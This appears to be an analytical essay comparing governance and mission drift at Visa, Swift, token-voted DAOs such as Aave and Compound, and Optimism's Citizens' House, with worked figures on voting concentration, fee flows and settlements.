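When a shopper spent $100 on a Visa card around 2000, the shop received about $98. The shopper's bank took about $1.40 as an interchange fee, and the shop's bank kept most of the rest. The federal judge Barbara Jones described this division in *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A. Inc* (2001), her ruling on a government lawsuit against the card networks, and explained that the networks set the interchange fee. A bank that issued many cards had more votes and more to gain from a high fee. Some large retailers believed they would have to keep accepting the cards even if the price rose steeply.

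The by-laws that Visa U.S.A. (2007) drafted for its restructuring confirm the link between votes and use. They bar a bank from casting "votes arising from issuance" of debit cards if it also votes at Mastercard based on its Mastercard debit cards. They guarantee board seats to members with less than $1 billion a year in card sales, but only in proportion to those members' combined volume. They leave the exact number of votes per dollar to the certificate of incorporation. Service fees also depended on payments volume, according to Visa's *Amendment No. 1 to Form 10-K*.

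By 2007 five banks, out of about 13,300 members, held more than half of Visa's American arm. insideARM's *Visa Announces Earnings, Restructuring in Advance of IPO* lists JPMorgan Chase with 23.4 per cent, Bank of America with 11.5, National City with 8, Citigroup with 5.5, U.S. Bancorp with 5.1 and Wells Fargo with 5. If votes matched these holdings, the five largest could outvote everyone else, which gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 5. Hock's principle that no group of banks should dominate had become hard to defend, although much of the concentration came from bank mergers, and the voting rule gave larger banks more votes.

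Large holdings did not guarantee a board seat. American Banker's *Visa Reorg Vote Near; Where Does B of A Sit?* describes a plan that would have left Bank of America without one. The bank's chief executive was reportedly interested in setting up its own card network. A bank that size had leverage even without a director, because it could take its cards elsewhere.

### What the courts objected to

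The U.S. Department of Justice sued Visa and Mastercard in October 1998. Its *Complaint* alleged that the same large banks controlled both by sitting on the board of one and on important committees of the other. It also challenged rules that barred members from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

Jones rejected the claim about shared control because the government had not proved that shared control significantly reduced competition. She ruled against the ban on rival cards. American Express had offered to work with banks from 1996, but none accepted, because a bank that did would have lost the right to issue Visa and Mastercard cards. The ban also protected the banks from competition with one another, since none could gain an advantage by offering a rival network's card. Pindyck (2007), who had been Mastercard's expert witness, reports in *Governance, Issuance Restrictions, and Competition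 in Payment Card Networks* that six banks agreed to issue American Express cards after the networks lost their appeal.

The ban is fairly strong evidence of drift from Hock's principle that members should be free to compete. But much of the original purpose survived. Jones found that the networks set their own fees to cover costs, not to maximise retained earnings. The share of American households with a credit or charge card rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 68 per cent in 1998, and Visa's expert calculated that prices to cardholders fell by 20 per cent between 1984 and 1999. Visa had become the near-universal payment system that Hock wanted, but its rules shielded its owners from competition. The rules also left merchants to pay a fee they had no say in, though this was not drift, because merchants had been excluded from the beginning.

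Walmart and other retailers eventually sued Visa and Mastercard for requiring merchants who accepted their credit cards to also accept their more expensive debit cards. The networks settled in 2003 for more than $3 billion.

Visa's share of the settlement was about $2 billion, and its board soon voted to penalise any of its 100 largest debit card issuers that switched to another brand, according to American Banker's *Visa You Can't Leave Us Even If You Don't Love Us*. The penalty was the share of Visa's debit volume that the bank had moved, multiplied by the unpaid part of the settlement. A bank that moved 5 per cent of the volume while $1.5 billion was outstanding would owe $75 million. The rule is a poor example of big banks favouring themselves, because it applied to large members and stopped them from leaving smaller members to pay the rest of the settlement.

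### The banks exchange votes for shares

Mastercard, which also belonged to its member banks, converted first, selling shares to the public at $39 each in May 2006. About a year later they traded at $168. Mastercard set aside $665 million of the proceeds for legal costs. It also gave about a tenth of its equity to a new charity, the Mastercard Foundation, but the banks kept a large stake. Nationwide's charitable assignment is a stronger safeguard because members who sign it give up the whole windfall.

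In October 2007 Visa (2007) announced that it had completed its restructuring with broad approval from members. Most of its regional associations became subsidiaries of a new company, Visa Inc. The National Credit Union Administration, a US regulator, explained that American members received free shares according to the fees they had generated. insideARM put the company's value at nearly $24 billion and the American region's share at about 55 per cent. On those figures, JPMorgan Chase's stake was worth about $3 billion, and a credit union that had generated 0.01 per cent of the American fees would have received shares worth about $1.3 million.

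The members with the most votes therefore stood to receive the largest windfalls, but they would also pay most of any increase in Visa's charges to banks. If Visa raised those charges by $100 million a year, a bank with 5 per cent of both the volume and the shares would pay $5 million more, and its shares would earn $5 million more. It could sell the shares, but it would still pay the higher charges. Such a bank gains from conversion mainly if it expects to use the network less, or if the extra profit comes from growth or from somebody else, such as merchants.

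Lawsuits gave Visa another reason to go public. It planned to use part of the money from the share sale for possible legal costs, and a committee would decide how much to hold in reserve. A listed company with independent directors was also harder to portray as a group of competitors agreeing on prices.

Visa's *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1* (2008) offered 406 million shares at an expected $37 to $42 each. They sold for $44 in March 2008, raising nearly $18 billion. The banks' remaining shares generally carried no votes, and any voting shares a member bank bought for itself would automatically convert to a non-voting class. Digital Transactions reported that only seven of the 18 directors came from financial institutions, while ten were independent. Visa's *Class B-1, B-2, B-3 and C Common Stockholders Information* describes a cap that stops any holder from owning more than 15 per cent of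 the voting shares.

Conversion replaced Visa's founding rules and its board. Those changes are two of the clearest signs of drift, but conversion also ended the formal link between revenue and votes. The banks kept some leverage because they were still Visa's main customers. Pindyck expected both card networks to keep operating largely in the banks' interests.

### How Swift turns fees into board seats

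Swift has been a Belgian cooperative since 1973 and connects more than 11,000 organisations in over 200 countries and territories. It had issued 108,192 shares at the start of 2024. The by-laws of Swift (2024) require each shareholder's stake to be proportional to what it pays for network services. The board redistributes the shares at least every three years. Members whose portion of the fees has fallen give up shares, and members whose portion has grown must buy them.

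Swift sets the price of its shares from its latest accounts, and a departing member waives any claim to a higher price. Members can transfer shares only to another eligible institution, as part of a merger or similar reorganisation.

Shareholders vote by country on whom to propose for the board. Swift publishes the formula:

| Countries, ranked by shares held | Directors each | Total |
|---|---|---|
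| First six | 2 | 12 |
| Next ten | 1 | 10 |
| All others, grouped together | Shared | Up to 3 |

Among the six countries whose banks hold the most shares, one with 20 per cent would get no more board seats than one with 6 per cent. Each director has one vote, so when all 25 attend, these six countries are one vote short of a majority. At shareholders' meetings each share carries one vote, but no country can cast more than 20 per cent of the votes. Changing the by-laws takes 75 per cent of the votes, and changing the cooperative's stated purpose takes 80 per cent.

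Redistributing Swift's shares changes who governs it. The 2015 reallocation moved about 10 per cent of the shares and changed which countries had board seats, according to Swift's *Share Re-Allocation and Board Changes* (2015). WatersTechnology's *Swift Appoints First Indian And Chinese Representatives To Board* reported that an earlier round of appointments brought in the first directors from India and China. The Agentic AI Foundation has no similar mechanism for reallocating its guaranteed Platinum seats.

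Small users have less protection. Directors must work for a shareholder or a related organisation, and a user whose fees would earn it fewer than five shares can choose to hold none, but then has no vote. Long service can also entrench individuals. Yawar Shah retired in December 2022 after 16 years as chair, according to PYMNTS's *Swift Board's Chair Retires; Deputy Takes Interim Leadership Role*. The 2024 by-laws limit chairs to eight years and, from 2026, most directors to nine.

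### Low cost and neutrality

Swift's by-laws state that the cooperative lowers costs for its users, and its shareholding rule gives it a reason to do so. If Swift overcharged, its owners would mostly be paying themselves, because they are also its customers. The rule does not protect users who hold no shares, and large banks could still vote themselves generous volume discounts. Nor does the rule prove that prices are low. A fall in the price of a message would prove little, because computing and telecommunications have become vastly cheaper since 1973. A better test would compare Swift's prices with its costs, and the price per message for its smallest users with the price for its largest.

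Swift also says that its board's make-up is meant to uphold "strict neutrality". Governments have tested that neutrality more severely than Swift's members have. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain Swift's records of payment messages. The public learned of this in 2006, and a 2010 agreement between the European Union and the United States set conditions for further transfers. In 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks because EU law required it to, and in 2022 it did the same to several Russian banks.

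Swift's decision to suspend some Iranian banks again in November 2018 is more troubling. The United States had restored its sanctions and warned that Swift could face penalties, but the EU opposed the American policy and had not ordered a disconnection. Swift said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The suspension is good evidence that a powerful state can override Swift's neutrality, but weak evidence about the influence of the banks that pay for Swift, since they lose business when other banks leave the network. The two kinds of pressure can overlap, though, because a government can threaten the large banks that employ Swift's directors, giving those banks their own reasons to want Swift to comply.

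The National Bank of Belgium leads public oversight of Swift, working with the other central banks of the G10 group of wealthy countries. These overseers concentrate on security and reliability, and have traditionally relied on persuasion. Their persuasion has force because many of Swift's owners are banks that need the central banks' goodwill. But this oversight is not designed to keep prices low or to shield Swift from sanctions policy.

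### Why did only one convert?

| Possible cause | Visa before it converted | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Regulators supervised member banks; courts enforced competition law | Central banks also oversee the network itself |
| Limits on seats | Generally one director per bank | No more than two directors per country |
| Resaleable value | None until members replaced their rights with shares | Shares change hands at a value taken from the accounts |
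| Litigation risk | High, mainly from merchants | Lower, because most heavy users are owners |
| Outside investors | None | None |

Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but they weaken some simple explanations. Visa had no outside investors when its members chose to end member ownership, so the lack of outside investors did not prevent the change, although it has spared Swift from pressure to pay dividends. Limits on board seats did not keep Visa member-owned either.

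A ban on selling shares is useful only while members want to keep it. For 37 years, Visa's members held rights they could not sell, and then they replaced those rights. Swift's members could do something similar with 75 per cent of the votes, and they have amended their by-laws 24 times. Swift has no asset lock, so if its members wound it up, they would share whatever was left after paying its debts.

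The most plausible explanation for the difference is who pays. Merchants supplied much of the money in Visa's system but had no vote, which gave the banks an outside source of profit and created a large group of customers with reason to sue. If Swift raised prices, the increase would fall largely on its owners. Central-bank oversight may also have discouraged a sale, but Swift has never tested this.

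Visa Europe is a useful partial comparison. It remained an association owned by its member banks in 2007, when it handled about 30 per cent of Visa's worldwide card sales. Electronic Payments International noted that its members had the right to sell it to Visa Inc., even though European regulators wanted a European-owned network. Visa Inc. bought it in 2016. The European banks faced competition cases of their own, so litigation may have influenced them too, but unlike Swift's members, they had a buyer.

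## Voting by token in DAOs, and the Aave dispute

Swift's members must buy or give up shares as their use of the network changes, which keeps their votes roughly in line with the fees they pay. A DAO with a tradable token has no such rule, so its heaviest users may have no votes.

Tokens therefore measure capital held, which only partly overlaps with revenue contributed. The two overlap because DAOs such as Compound gave tokens to users as rewards, and because business partners sometimes invest. In November 2026, for example, Payward, the company behind the crypto exchange Kraken, announced that it and its clients had bought a stake in AAVE, the token of the lending service Aave (Payward, 2026). Payward and Aave were also exploring projects together.

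Most DAOs provide better evidence of how investors vote than of how customers vote. The dispute that began at Aave in December 2025 is closer to a case of influence tied to revenue, because one side was a company that earned money from Aave's users through the website it ran.

### How a token vote works

The details differ between DAOs, but a binding vote usually goes like this:

1. The founders create the tokens and divide them among themselves, their staff, investors, users and a treasury that the DAO controls.
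2. Owners trade the tokens, and the votes go with them.
3. An owner votes directly or assigns the votes to a delegate. The owner keeps the tokens and can change delegates later.
4. Someone makes a formal proposal, often after a forum discussion and an informal poll. Many DAOs require the proposer to hold or represent a minimum number of votes.
5. The software records how many votes each address has at a set moment, so tokens bought afterwards do not count.
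6. When voting closes, the software checks whether the proposal has reached the quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid decision, and whether enough of them are in favour.
7. A successful proposal waits in a queue, often for a few days. The software then carries it out, for example by moving money or replacing code. Some DAOs let a small group cancel it during the wait.

Other votes only express an opinion. Many DAOs hold these on Snapshot, a website that just counts token votes, so somebody still has to carry out the result.

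A quorum is meant to stop a few people from deciding for everyone, but it gives little protection against one very large voter. Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens, owners have delegated 2 million of them, and the quorum is 500,000. A delegate with 42 per cent of the delegated votes has 840,000, which is enough to meet the quorum alone. Any proposal that delegate votes for will pass unless other delegates cast more than 840,000 votes against it.

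### A few delegates hold most of the votes

Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate held a median of about 42 per cent of delegated votes across 52 DAOs. The five largest together held a median of 89 per cent, and the ten largest 98 per cent. The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2. The largest delegate's share ranged from under 5 per cent in one DAO to 100 per cent in another.

In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates' votes could be compared with a reachable quorum, or 63 per cent, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The share was about the same among DAOs that had completed a vote in the past year, so dormant organisations do not explain it. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the votes that owners had delegated. Including those, one delegate could meet the quorum in 24 of 49 DAOs, or about half.

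The percentages refer to delegated votes, which may be a small part of all tokens. If owners had delegated a tenth of the supply, a delegate with 42 per cent of those votes would control only 4.2 per cent of all tokens. That may still be enough to dominate, because few people vote. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals equalled 4.3 per cent of the token supply.

Madhwal and colleagues could not link addresses to the people behind them, and an address does not always correspond to one person. One investor can spread tokens over many addresses, in which case the figures understate concentration. An exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at a single address. A delegate with 42 per cent of the votes may own hardly any tokens and represent thousands of people, each of whom can choose somebody else.

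Their sample is also limited to DAOs that appear on Tally and vote on a blockchain, so it misses those that rely on Snapshot or committees, as well as most failed DAOs. It covers a single day, 5 October 2026, so it cannot show whether votes were becoming more concentrated.

Earlier studies also found that voting power was concentrated. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that a small number of addresses held most of the voting power in Compound, the exchange Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger and colleagues, 2023) reported high concentration across 21 DAOs. The results cannot be used to show a trend, because the studies chose different organisations, by different rules, at different times. A share of delegated votes also differs from a share of all tokens or of the votes cast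 on a proposal.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, asked whether delegates want the same things as the people they represent. They collected discussions from 14 DAO forums, used language models to identify participants' priorities, and compared these with delegates' behaviour. Delegations often did not match token holders' stated priorities. Messias and Ide partly blame websites such as Tally, which sort delegates by voting power and so steer new votes towards those who already have the most. However, forum users are an unusually active minority, and most of them had posted only once or twice.

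Growth does not clearly make voting power in DAOs less concentrated. Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs with more valuable tokens tended to have more token holders and more delegates, but the link between token value and how evenly votes were spread was too weak to distinguish from chance. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Concentrated votes and drift

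Fritsch and colleagues rarely saw the most powerful voters overturn the choice of the wider community. This is some evidence that concentrated votes need not lead to drift from founding values, although a large holder can also discourage proposals it would vote down before they reach a vote.

Compound had a more worrying case in July 2024. Its token holders voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to place 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, in an investment product run by a group around a large holder known as Humpy. Opponents called it a raid on the treasury. Within days, and before any tokens had moved, Humpy agreed to drop the plan in return for a proposal to share part of Compound's reserves with token holders who locked up their tokens. The vote is good evidence that people can use bought votes to try to take an organisation's money. The compromise was closer to a building society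 windfall, since it offered cash to token holders in general.

### Who should get Aave's swap fees?

Aave grew out of ETHLend, a lending project that raised $16 million by selling tokens in 2017. A company now called Aave Labs built the lending software. The DAO governs that software and receives the income from lending, which Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, put at $140 million in 2025. Most users reach the service through app.aave.com, a website that Aave Labs owns and runs.

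The website also lets users swap one token for another. Under an arrangement with the trading service ParaSwap, the DAO received the surplus when a swap got a better price than quoted. In December 2025 a delegate who posts as EzR3aL pointed out, in the forum thread *Aave Cowswap Integration*, that Aave Labs had switched to another service, CoW Swap. Users now paid a fee of 0.15 to 0.25 per cent, or $15 to $25 on a $10,000 swap, and the money no longer went to the DAO. EzR3aL traced one weekly payment of about $152,000 and estimated the fees at more than $10 million a year. Aave Labs later put its income from swaps at $12 million to $24 million a year.

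Most of the sum came from a new charge on users, though critics often described all of it as money the DAO had lost. Aave Labs said the ParaSwap surplus had been worth about $200,000 to $250,000 a quarter, and elsewhere in the same thread gave a figure of $50,000 to $75,000 a month. On these figures, the DAO lost at most about $1 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its income. The larger question was who should profit from the Aave name in future.

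Aave Labs replied that the website was its own product. It paid for the engineers, security and customer support, and anyone else was free to build a rival site. It said it had donated the surplus because it could not collect the money itself at the time, mainly for regulatory reasons. It also argued that CoW Swap gave users better protection from traders who profit by trading ahead of other people's orders.

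The critics also had a good case. Marc Zeller, a former Aave employee whose firm, the Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), worked for the DAO, said that teams paid by the DAO had kept the lending service running for years while one private company controlled the brand and website. The DAO had also paid for a redesign of the brand and for some of the earlier swap software. LlamaRisk, a risk adviser to the DAO, noted that there were no signed terms between the DAO and Aave Labs.

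Aave's founding documents don't settle whether this was drift. Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, argues that Aave had always promised that its token holders would own and govern it. But a forum member quoted a white paper for ETHLend that planned for a Swiss foundation or company to own the application. Aave Labs says the DAO's first proposal gave token holders the lending service and its fees, and left income from the website to the company. The strongest evidence of drift is that a company with a financial interest ended a payment to the DAO without asking the token holders or even telling them.

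### The Christmas vote

Ernesto Boado was Aave's chief technology officer before co-founding BGD Labs, another firm that the DAO paid for technical work. On 16 December 2025 he proposed that Aave Labs and any other holders of Aave's domain names, social media accounts and naming rights transfer them to a legal entity controlled by the DAO. He asked parties with a direct conflict of interest to abstain, though the rules did not require it.

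Five days later Aave Labs put Boado's proposal to a vote without consulting him, according to DL News' *Aave Labs critics lose key DAO vote*. Kulechov said the discussion had been extensive and token holders were ready to decide. Boado called the move "disgraceful" and urged people to abstain in protest. Voting closed on Christmas Day.

The timing may have kept some holders from voting. Aave's Snapshot page counts the tokens each address holds when a proposal is submitted. Boado pointed out that people who kept their tokens at an exchange had no warning and could not move them in time, whereas Aave Labs knew when it would submit the proposal. Madhwal and colleagues warn that control of the agenda can decide a matter before anyone votes. In this case Aave Labs, which had the most to lose, chose the timing and the wording. It used Boado's first draft, before he had revised it in response to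 comments.

| Choice | Share of votes | Approximate tokens | Approximate addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 55% | 994,000 | 90 |
| Abstain | 41% | 741,000 | 1,060 |
| In favour | 3.5% | 63,000 | 30 |

DL News reported the shares, and Boado's later forum post gave the numbers of addresses and the number of tokens against. The other two token figures follow from that number and the shares. On average, an address that opposed the proposal had about 11,000 votes and one that abstained had about 700.

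Boado estimated from public records that 600,000 to 700,000 of the votes against came from a single cluster of addresses linked to Aave Labs and people connected to it. He was an interested party and invited corrections, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. If he was right, the proposal would still have lost without the cluster's votes, but the cluster would have decided the result if everyone who abstained had voted in favour. The proposal would then have received about 804,000 votes and still lost, while on his estimate it would have won by more than two to one without the cluster.

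Not everyone who abstained would have voted in favour. Some objected only to the rushed process. Voters also had sensible reasons to oppose the proposal, which did not say who would run the website or respond to an attack on it after the transfer. Some of its supporters had money at stake, since firms such as BGD Labs and ACI competed with Aave Labs for influence and the DAO's budget.

Kulechov had recently bought $15 million worth of AAVE, and critics suspected that he wanted the votes. After the result he wrote that he had not used those tokens in the vote and had never intended to. Another forum member replied that this was easy to say once the votes were no longer needed, and asked which tokens he had voted with. The purchase mattered far less than the tokens that Aave Labs and its associates already held. At that week's price of just under $155, $15 million would buy about 97,000 tokens,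 while the votes against exceeded all the others by about 190,000.

### The settlement of 2026

Aave Labs won the vote but offered a compromise seven weeks later. The first version, published on 12 February, would send all revenue from Aave-branded products to the DAO and create a foundation to look after the trademarks, while the DAO would pay for the company's work. Crypto Valley Journal (2026) described it as an attempt at a "grand bargain". An initial poll closed on 1 March with only 52.6 per cent in favour (The Block, *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing*, 2026). A revised version then passed with 75 per cent (yyctrader, *Aave DAO Votes to Consolidate All Revenue Under AAVE Token*).

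Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave Will Win Framework* sets out the revised terms. The company gives the DAO all revenue from its Aave products except users' incentives and partners' shares of revenue. It reports the figures every quarter, and an independent third party verifies them. It also promises to work only on Aave. In return it receives $25 million over 12 months, 75,000 AAVE over four years and further grants. It must return any of the $25 million it doesn't spend, unless the DAO lets it keep the money for the next budget.

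This resolved the original grievance, because the swap fees now go to the DAO. Aave Labs gave up little, though, since the $25 million grant is more than its highest estimate of a year's swap fees. The grant also covers most of the work of BGD Labs and ACI, which were leaving and had together cost the DAO about $9 million a year. Subtracting that amount leaves a cost of roughly $16 million, compared with swap fees of $12 million to $24 million. The DAO may come close to breaking even in the first year, before counting the tokens and the further grants.

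The departures may matter more than the money. Zeller had warned that skilled people would leave if the DAO no longer rewarded merit. Aave Labs now maintains the older versions of the lending software as well as the new one. It has also taken over technical reviews of governance proposals, the tools for submitting them and the security of the forum where members debate them. Token holders now have a stronger claim on the revenue, but they depend more on one supplier. If Aave Labs asks for a larger budget when the grant runs out, token holders will have fewer other people to turn to.

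Control of the brand also remained undecided. The revised settlement dropped the detailed plan for a foundation and promised a separate proposal within 180 days. Jones (2026), in *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*, reports that a plan for a foundation in the Cayman Islands appeared in October 2026. The publisher marked the article as having had no human review. Creating the foundation would not transfer any assets, and token holders would vote separately on the trademark, the domain names and the code. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since one forum member had estimated that such a foundation would take about $30,000 to set up and $75,000 a year to run, and the DAO earned $140 million in 2025.

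Aave's case fits the leverage of an irreplaceable supplier better than simple vote-buying. Aave Labs controlled the main route to Aave's customers, and its critics worried that it might copy the software and take those customers elsewhere. Its votes protected that position. But the company still needed the other token holders' goodwill, and the row was expensive for everyone. AAVE's price fell 22 per cent in December, though the wider crypto market may explain some of that. The pressure was enough to return the fees to the DAO, even though the critics had lost the vote.

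### Do delegation, delays and emergency powers help?

Delegation is meant to give small holders a voice without making them study every proposal. It helped raise participation at Aave, where about 1,200 addresses took part in the December vote, directly or through delegates, and turnout broke records despite the holiday. Active delegates such as Zeller had kept people aware of the issue. But delegation is a weak safeguard against concentrated votes. At Aave it could not outweigh the large holders on the other side, and across DAOs it often concentrates votes among a few delegates. Owners can switch delegates, which should keep delegates honest, but only if owners pay attention, and the findings of Messias and Ide suggest that many do not.

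Delays have a better record, with one clear success and one clear failure at Compound. In July 2024, the waiting period gave opponents time to bargain before the treasury's tokens moved. In September 2021, token holders approved a faulty upgrade, nobody stopped it in time despite the delay, and the software handed out tokens it should have kept. The correction then had to go through the same slow process. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a delay is useful only if somebody notices the problem and has the power to stop the proposal.

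A delay also has no effect on decisions that never enter the queue. Aave Labs redirected the swap fees by changing its own website, which needed no vote. The December ballot had no code attached to it, so there was nothing to delay.

Emergency powers have worked against technical faults. In November 2023, after someone found a vulnerability, Aave paused some of its markets quickly because a small group could order the pause. Token holders then voted on how to restore the markets. However, a pause cannot recover tokens that have already been sent out, as Compound's fault in 2021 showed.

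There is much less evidence that emergency powers protect a DAO's purpose from its richest members. A group with a veto could block a raid on the treasury, but it could also block a proposal that threatens its own friends. Much depends on who appoints the group, what it may stop and whether token holders can replace it. Under the 2026 settlement, Aave Labs took over coordinating the group that holds emergency powers at Aave. That may be sensible for software faults, because the company knows the code best, but it is a poor arrangement for a dispute with the company itself.

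## Optimism, which gave seats to those who brought in revenue

At Aave, people who paid fees had no votes unless they also held tokens. Optimism tried giving votes to those who brought in revenue, whether or not they held tokens. Optimism is a family of blockchains that handle transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the larger network they rely on. The chains share free software called the OP Stack. In 2025 many of them belonged to a network called the Superchain, whose members paid part of their revenue into a common treasury. The revenue came from gas, the fee users pay on each transaction.

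Optimism had also promised to fund public goods, such as open-source software and research that anyone can use. Its Retro Funding programme paid people in OP, Optimism's token, after their work proved useful. The Optimism Foundation administers the organisation, and OP Labs, a public benefit corporation, develops its software.

Optimism had two voting chambers. Votes in the Token House are based on OP tokens, as in most DAOs, while each member of the Citizens' House had one vote. According to Optimism's *Citizens' House Overview*, the Citizens' House was meant to reduce the concentration of power and guard against capture of the Token House.

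### From invited citizens to contributors

Optimism's *Citizens' House History and Evolution* recounts that the Foundation picked the first 24 citizens, and members then invited others until there were 146. One of their main jobs was to allocate Retro Funding. In 2025 Optimism began choosing citizens by their contributions instead of by invitation. *Governance in Season 8* (2025) argues that votes should go to those who pay into shared resources and bear the consequences of the decisions.

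Optimism's *Eligibility Framework and Principles* sets out the rules for Season 8, which began on 31 July 2025. For chains and apps, the rules relied on activity from January to May 2025.

| Group | How to qualify | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | At least 2 per cent of the revenue that all chains contributed, or a place in the top 15 | At least 15 |
| Apps | At least 0.5 per cent of the gas used across the Superchain, or a place in the top 100 | At least 100 |
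| Users | Regular use over several months, a first transaction before June 2024, and proof of being a real person | Up to 1,100 |

The minimum number of seats mattered because revenue was so concentrated. Base, a chain built by the crypto exchange Coinbase, accounted for 87 per cent of the Superchain's transaction revenue in the first half of 2025, according to a report cited in SEEDGov's *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025). If contributions to the treasury had followed the same split, at most six other chains could have reached 2 per cent. The top-15 rule would then have given at least eight seats to chains below 2 per cent.

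Once a chain had qualified, paying more brought no more votes. Base had one vote in the Citizens' House, the same as the fifteenth-largest chain, and an organisation that qualified as both a chain and an app still got only one. The threshold resembled the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum tier, except that Optimism recalculated eligibility every season, so early members' seats were not permanent.

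### Members could object but not propose

Most of the new House's powers were vetoes. For a software upgrade, the process went like this:

1. Developers wrote the upgrade.
2. The Developer Advisory Board, an elected group of technical experts, approved it.
3. The upgrade went ahead unless token holders, chains, apps or users objected in sufficient numbers within a week.
4. If they did, the proposal went to an appeals process.

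A veto needed a smaller proportion of objectors when several groups agreed. A separate board proposed budgets, which went through a similar process. Citizens also voted directly on the organisation's overall goals and in some elections.

A forum member replying to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b* complained that "a veto isn't shared power", only a failsafe. The criticism was fair, because a veto can block a new budget but cannot restart a programme that the Foundation has stopped running.

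No group came close to vetoing an upgrade. Agora, the website where Optimism's token holders vote, lists six upgrades that went to both chambers between September 2025 and spring 2026. Objections peaked at 3.57 per cent, against the 17 per cent needed for a veto. It is hard to tell whether members were content or not paying attention, because Optimism had designed the system so that busy members could stay silent unless they disagreed.

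### How contributors voted on public goods

There is no good evidence that revenue contributors voted against public-goods spending. In early 2025, before the new rules, Optimism invited staff from chains, past recipients of Retro Funding and other community members to vote alongside the existing citizens. One cluster of voters consistently favoured larger budgets for work with little direct connection to the Superchain's growth. These voters tended to know less about the OP Stack and to have received more money in an earlier funding round.

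People who worked for chains and apps seemed to vote according to their own preferences rather than their employers' interests. SEEDGov reported that personal values mattered more than roles. Few builders took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how chains would vote as organisations.

The results did give Optimism reason to worry that recipients were voting money to themselves. Its new rules gave seats to apps but not to people who built developer tools, on the grounds that they did not contribute revenue directly. This reduced that conflict of interest but probably also removed some of the voters most likely to defend Retro Funding.

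In late July 2025, only the Citizens' House could veto two Retro Funding programmes for the coming season, one for apps and one for developer tools. Each had a proposed budget of 8 million OP, and both went through. The votes closed just as the new membership rules took effect, so they are only modest evidence about the members who brought in revenue, but there is no sign that those members tried to block either programme.

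Retro Funding had already moved away from a strict idea of public goods. By spring 2025 it was rewarding apps for transactions and user numbers, and some of the money went to memecoins, tokens that people trade largely as a joke. For Season 8 the Foundation also ended the citizens' vote on the formulas that score projects. It explained in *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* that voters without technical expertise had found the choice difficult and could make the results volatile. These changes began before contributors had seats by right, so the seats cannot have caused them.

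### The Foundation led the changes of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Retro Funding stops for at least 12 months | The Foundation |
| 28 January | Half of Superchain revenue to go on buying OP for a year | Token House, with 84.4 per cent in favour, followed by a joint vote |
| 18 February | Base announces that it will move to its own software | Base |
| Early June | The Citizens' House pauses indefinitely | The Foundation |
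| 15 July | Three councils close, the rulebook changes and the Foundation gets 12 more months managing the treasury's ether | Token House, with about 99 per cent in favour each time |
| 20 August | 546.9 million OP set aside for users goes to a Foundation fund | Token House, with 62 per cent in favour |

Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) says that the organisation ended Retro Funding because it needed to concentrate on the OP Stack and business customers. It says that public goods remain central to Optimism's vision, and that coordinating many separate teams had proved inefficient. From then on, voters would hold OP Labs to account rather than direct the spending themselves. In *Governance Review #81*, written for L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the Token House, Gonzalez (2026) called this pragmatic but warned that it left less room for community participation.

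The fall in the token's price is another possible explanation, since it might have led Optimism to cut its grants whoever held the votes. The Defiant's *Optimism Voters Approve OP Buyback Plan Tied to Superchain Revenue* reports that OP lost 79 per cent of its value in the year to late January. Budgets that voters had approved in OP in mid-2025 had lost more than half their value in ether.

The buybacks were meant to link demand for OP to the Superchain's growth. The 84.4 per cent approval reported by TodayOnChain came from token holders. The plan also needed 60 per cent in a joint vote of both chambers, and the Foundation soon described it as approved. Agora's list does not break the joint vote down by group, so it does not show how the chains voted.

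Buybacks mainly benefit token holders. If the chains had captured Optimism, one would expect them to vote for lower contributions, not for spending their contributions on OP. The buybacks also did not take money directly from Retro Funding, which had its own reserve of about 775 million OP. Critics objected that Optimism would be buying tokens while continuing to issue new ones. The Season 9 announcement warned that investors tend to press for payouts at the expense of reinvestment, yet it went on to promote a plan to spend half the revenue on supporting the token. The Foundation replied that the plan would not reduce funds for development.

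The Foundation also controlled the agenda. Agora lists it as the proposer of every vote in 2026, although elected councils drafted some of the proposals. In an earlier petition, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that voters relied on the Foundation "to even create proposals".

Stopping Retro Funding was a clear change in spending, but it is uncertain whether the change will last. Retro Funding could restart in January 2027 at the earliest. The Foundation said it might propose using the reserve for something else, but Agora's list of votes up to November 2026 includes no such proposal.

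### Why the Citizens' House closed

Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* gives two main reasons for the pause. Participation by chains, apps and users was low and falling. Optimism was also moving towards OP Enterprise, its service for businesses, whose customers have more choice over which upgrades to adopt and can run the software themselves. The Foundation suggested that turnout had fallen because members faced less risk from decisions they disliked.

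The second reason is plausible for a large company with its own engineers. It is much weaker for ordinary users and small app developers, who can leave a chain but can't easily run one. It also has nothing to do with public goods, since being able to host software privately does not pay for open research.

Low turnout is a weak reason too, because Optimism had told members they only needed to take part if they objected. Turnout had also fallen in the Token House, which stayed open. Token holders cast 51.6 million votes on the Grants Council's charter in mid-2025, but only 22.5 million on closing the council a year later. Turnout there may have fallen partly because Optimism had stopped paying delegates to vote.

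The Foundation announced the citizens' suspension without giving them a vote on it, and the Token House alone approved the resulting changes to the Operating Manual, Optimism's rulebook. One forum member accused the Foundation of "officially killing the DAO". Another accepted much of its reasoning but asked what would now stop the largest token holders from dominating. The Foundation had set no conditions for reopening the Citizens' House, and this member wanted clear ones.

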